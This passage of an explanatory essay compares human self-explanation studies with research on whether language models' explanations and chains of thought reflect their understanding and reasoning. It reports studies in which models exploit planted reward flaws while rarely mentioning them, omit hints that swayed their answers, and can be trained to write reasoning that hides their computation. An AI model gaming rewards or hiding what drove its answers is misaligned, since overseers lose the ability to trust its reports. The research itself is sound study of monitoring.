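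Other results on recent models are mixed. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that on 77 questions from the American law school admission test, reasoning corrected four of GPT-5's answers and six of Claude Opus 4's without making any right answers wrong. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests models on trick questions, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car across the street. Reasoning improved the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 3 percentage points, but it lowered GPT-5.4's score on questions about everyday physics by 27 points and Claude's on ambiguous wording by 20. Each category had only five questions, so one question going from always right to always wrong would lower a category score by 20 points.

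None of these questions resembles an artificial grammar or a list of vehicles with exceptions. A rerun of the vehicle task could settle more than the original did if it added two conditions. In one, the model would write about each vehicle without explaining its class. In the other, it would explain the class only after learning it. People faced these conditions, and a model that had trouble only when it explained would match them much more closely.

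## Do a model's explanations show what it understands and how it answered?

People read a model's explanations to judge whether it understands a subject, and its chain of thought to see how it reached an answer. As with people, a model's explanations could accurately reflect what it understands while its chain of thought misrepresents how it answered, or the reverse. Researchers test understanding by asking a model to use what it has just explained. They test whether it reports how it answered by changing something in the question and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it.

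### Defining a rhyme scheme and using it

In an ABAB poem, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o explained this scheme correctly, failed to follow it when writing, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

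They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define a haiku wrongly and also write faulty ones, so an examiner can learn a lot from a few questions. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, a correct definition is much weaker evidence of understanding.

To test this, the researchers had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2 percent of the definitions right. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. These are the failure rates for some of the models:

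| Model | Misjudged an example | Failed to produce one | Failed to edit one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | about 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | about 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | about 28% | 40% | 40% |

The paper gives the overall rate for misjudged examples as 0.55, because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that this makes the numbers look bigger. The post halves all three columns, but according to the paper's table, the researchers rescaled only the first.

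The post's better objection is that people also memorise definitions they can't apply, and the study had no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues only give examples of mistakes they think a person who understood the concept would not make. The critic also wanted a human baseline, but guessed that people would fail less often than the models. Some of the errors may also be disagreements about unclear cases, since the psychology examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

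Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models' answers were consistent. A model produced an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether it fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Despite this consistency, DeepSeek-R1 failed about half of the editing tasks.

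In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. About 31 percent of the grades differed from those a model that understood would have given. In one case, a model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then disagreed with its own answer. The researchers count this as a misunderstanding by the model as grader, which seems harsh for what may be a single slip.

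These models date from early 2025 or before, but newer ones show a similar gap. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) tested whether models could use written information to improve a forecast. For instance, a note that a shop will close on Monday should lower the forecast for Monday's sales. Larger models usually explained the effect correctly, but even the largest sometimes failed to improve the forecast. The best two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, gave a correct explanation and improved the forecast in 75 percent of cases. No incorrect explanation came with an improved forecast, so incorrect explanations predicted failure more reliably than correct ones predicted success.

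*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) found a larger gap in a game where sellers compete by choosing their locations. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy about 30 percent of the time and almost never carried it out. GPT-5-mini did better. In one condition, it described the right strategy in 7 of 27 cases and carried it out in 7, but the reported numbers suggest that in four of the cases where it described the right strategy, it then did something else.

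People in the artificial grammar experiments had the opposite problem, since they could apply rules they couldn't state. An explanation can therefore overstate a model's understanding and understate a person's. A correct definition is good evidence that a model has learned the definition, but a few new examples are a much better test of whether the model can use it.

### Does explaining make a model less sure of itself?

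After people try to explain how a zipper works, they usually lower their rating of how well they understand it. No published experiment seems to have tested this in models by asking them to rate their understanding of something, explain it and rate it again. The closest experiments measure a model's confidence before and after it attempts a task.

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, had 164 people guess what was in 20 rough sketches, after a practice round with feedback. Two models did the same task 30 times each in 2024. Everyone predicted their score beforehand and estimated it afterwards, without being told which guesses were right. The last two columns show how far these numbers were from the true score on average, whether too high or too low:

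| | Sketches guessed correctly | Prediction before | Estimate after | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 13.5 |

Doing the task made people's estimates slightly more accurate and the models' estimates much less accurate. Gemini recognised about one of 20 sketches, then estimated that it had recognised 14. But when the models rated their confidence in each guess, they gave higher ratings to the right ones about as reliably as people did. They seem to have failed mainly at using those ratings to estimate how many they had got right.

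Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a university article on the study, quotes Oppenheimer's suggestion that a model might do better with "thousands or millions of trials". Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, tried something like this. They used reinforcement learning on 30,000 mathematics problems to train models to state their confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. Each statement earned a reward:

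reward = 1 − (stated confidence − target)²

Suppose a model solves a problem in 6 of 10 attempts. Before it reasons, the target is 0.6 on every attempt, because there is no information yet about how that attempt will go. After it answers, the target is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that outputs 0.9 after a wrong answer therefore receives only 0.19.

On questions unlike those in training, the smaller of their two models adjusted its confidence slightly in the right direction, raising it by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and lowering it by 3.6 points when it was wrong. On new mathematics problems, the average gap between its final confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.21 before this training to 0.03 after it.

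The researchers also trained some models to state their confidence only before reasoning and others only afterwards. When a right answer and a wrong one were picked at random, the models that stated their confidence afterwards had been more confident in the right one 75 to 81 percent of the time. For those that stated it before, the figure was 68 percent with the smaller model and 51 percent, about chance, with the larger. Some difference is inevitable, since a rating made in advance can't distinguish a good attempt at a problem from a bad one. Still, reasoning can give a model useful information about its answer.

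Models don't automatically learn to report that information. When Finlay and colleagues rewarded the smaller model only for right answers, its stated confidence didn't distinguish its right mathematics answers from its wrong ones. On a set of difficult science questions, it answered 39 percent correctly, and its confidence was about as inaccurate as if it had claimed to be certain every time.

It is also difficult to measure a model's confidence before it reasons. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 leading models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On mathematics, a model's confidence seemed to reflect its own ability, but this was because reasoning models tried to solve the problem before stating their confidence. Outside mathematics, the models mostly agreed on which questions were hard, but differed in how hard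 a question had to be before they expressed doubt. When the researchers excluded questions on which all the models agreed, more confident models did not reliably perform better.

A model version of the zipper experiment would need to prevent this kind of hidden attempt, but in other ways it would be easier to run than the original. People may lower their second rating because being asked again makes them doubt the first. With a model, a researcher can avoid this by asking one copy for a rating before it explains and another copy only afterwards. The researcher could then ask about missing teeth or a loose slider to find out which rating was more accurate.

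### Planting a hint

Researchers test whether a chain of thought reports what influenced an answer by asking a model the same question with and without a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option when the hint is there, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. If the model switches 40 answers and mentions the hint in 10 of those chains, the disclosure rate is 25 percent. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so careful studies also estimate how many switches happened by chance.

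Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. In one version, they gave models several sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote reasons for choosing it. Biasing the models towards wrong answers lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

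Those were older models that reasoned when prompted to. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint, including a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. The average disclosure rate was 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) puts the rate at well under 20 percent, which is true of many combinations of model and hint but not of the averages.

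Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on answers raised the disclosure rate at first, but the rate soon levelled off. They then trained models on tasks with a planted flaw that let a model earn the reward without solving the problem. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time but, in most of these tasks, mentioned it in fewer than 2 percent of their chains of thought, even though they were not penalised for mentioning it.

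Later work makes it hard to give one disclosure rate for the models of 2026. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that the results depend on how and where the hint appears. A disclosure rate therefore describes how a model responds to a particular kind of hint, and a low rate doesn't mean that most of what the model writes is false.

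A chain that omits the hint may contain no false statements. Suppose a hint leads a model to consider option C, and the model then finds and writes down a good argument for C. The argument may be a real part of how it reached the answer, even though the model would have argued for something else without the hint. Similarly, the shopper may truthfully report that the last pair of stockings felt softest.

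### Notes on a whiteboard

Imagine you have to solve a problem on a whiteboard, but every ten seconds you lose all memory of your work. In each interval, you can read the board and add one word. You would probably write down intermediate results and leave out how you got them. You might also use abbreviations that a visitor would misread.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) use this analogy for a chain of thought in *State over Tokens*. Like the board, the text is all that carries over from one step to the next. They compare it to the stored values in a running program, which serve to make the next step possible and can do so without describing the previous one.

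Their example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from the ones before it, by pairing them from opposite ends, multiplying each pair and adding the results:

42 = (1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1)

The program needs the earlier numbers to reach 42, but the list doesn't reveal the multiplications. Another program could compute two numbers at a time and write down only the second. A third could add 10 to every number it wrote and subtract 10 whenever it read one back. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, and still reach 42. Someone who read those numbers literally would misunderstand them.

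The example shows that text can support a calculation without accurately describing it, but not how often this happens in language models. A model learns to write from human text, in which "14" nearly always means 14, and ordinary training doesn't obviously push it towards a private code. Levy and colleagues do cite experiments in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still get accurate answers, which shows that a model can work this way when trained to. Missing steps are a more common problem than hidden meanings, since even an honest writer's notes leave out whatever the writer did in a single step.

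### When a model needs its notes

If a model has to write something down to solve a problem, a reader should be able to learn from what it wrote. Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025, as did Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng of the evaluation group METR. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), they found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

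This explains why hints are such a hard test. A model can process "a professor thinks the answer is C" in a single pass, without writing anything about it. An influence is harder to leave out of the written reasoning when using it takes more work. If the hint instead told the model to raise 7 to the fifth power, divide by 4 and choose the option whose number is the remainder, most models would have to write out some of the working to get 3, and a reader would see them using the hint.

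So the hint studies and the reply to them are compatible. A chain of thought should be a fairly good guide to long calculations and complicated plans, and a poor guide to simple preferences, such as a tendency to choose option A. The argument also depends on the reader being able to understand the chain of thought, which Levy and colleagues question.

Researchers can check whether a model relies on its chain of thought by cutting the chain short, inserting mistakes or deleting steps, and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that larger models tended to rely on their chains less, perhaps because they could solve more of the problems without them. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, another study found that size mattered less than the difficulty of the problem and the model's training. Models trained to reason relied on their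 chains more, especially on problems that took more computation, while large models without that training often didn't use theirs.

Even a reasoning model may write more than it needs to reach an answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites 2026 work by Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. They call this later reasoning performative. It can read just like the reasoning that led to the answer, so a reader can't tell from the words alone where the performative part begins.

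A chain of thought can also determine a model's answer and still explain it poorly. In Zhang's experiments with mirrored photographs, the models' answers followed the descriptions the models had written, some of which were false from the start.

### Are models like the shoppers?

The shoppers in the stocking experiment explained their choices afterwards, so the closest comparison is a model explaining an answer it has already given. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that such an explanation is just another run of the model, with the earlier answer as part of its input. The explanation has no built-in connection to the process that produced the answer.

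This argument may go too far. When a model rereads its earlier text, it recomputes the same internal values for that text as before, as Levy and colleagues point out in another context. An explanation could therefore draw on some of what went into the answer, but only experiments can establish whether it does. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which GPT-5 reported on its own decision processes about as well as people do. The researchers did not find this ability in GPT-4o. Human accuracy is a low standard here, since Nisbett and Bellows's students were often wrong about what had influenced them.

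Models can also produce fluent explanations that may not show how they reached their answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six leading models guess people's ages from answers they had written. In 603 sessions, the researchers then revealed the truth and asked the model to explain its reasoning. Only 4 of the explanations blamed the text or the setup. DeepSeek V4 began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, yet in a related test it was the least accurate of the six models and the most confident. The researchers interpreted such explanations as plausible text rather than a record of how the models made their guesses. That is reasonable, but they classified what the models wrote and didn't test what had caused the original guesses. They also didn't ask the models to try again after explaining, so the study can't show whether the explanations would have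 helped.

Like the shoppers, models offer reasons that would justify the answer and leave out a cause that wouldn't. Shoppers mentioned the stockings' qualities but not their position, and Turpin and colleagues' models discussed the question without mentioning that the example answers were all A. The reasons may have a similar origin, because both people and models have learned what a good reason sounds like, but that doesn't mean they invent reasons by the same process.

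Experiments on models can show much more about a single answer than experiments on people can. Nisbett and Wilson could detect the effect of position only across a group of shoppers, but a researcher can give a model the same question hundreds of times, with and without the hint, and estimate how much the hint changed its answer. The researcher can also delete one sentence from a model's chain of thought and let the model continue, which isn't possible with a person's thoughts.

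Ericsson and Simon distinguished the steps people attend to from the causes they are unaware of, and a similar distinction seems to apply to models. A model that can't multiply 24 by 36 in one pass has to write down the partial product 144, much as a person has to keep it in mind.

Training also affects what models say about themselves, more directly than upbringing affects what people say about themselves. Developers can reward models for disclosing what influenced their answers, as well as for answering correctly. A 2025 workshop paper cited in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* reports that training models to mention such influences helped them acknowledge biases they had picked up in reinforcement learning. But a model could also learn to mention hints that made no difference to its answer. To tell whether an admission is true,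 researchers still have to remove the hint and see whether the answer changes.
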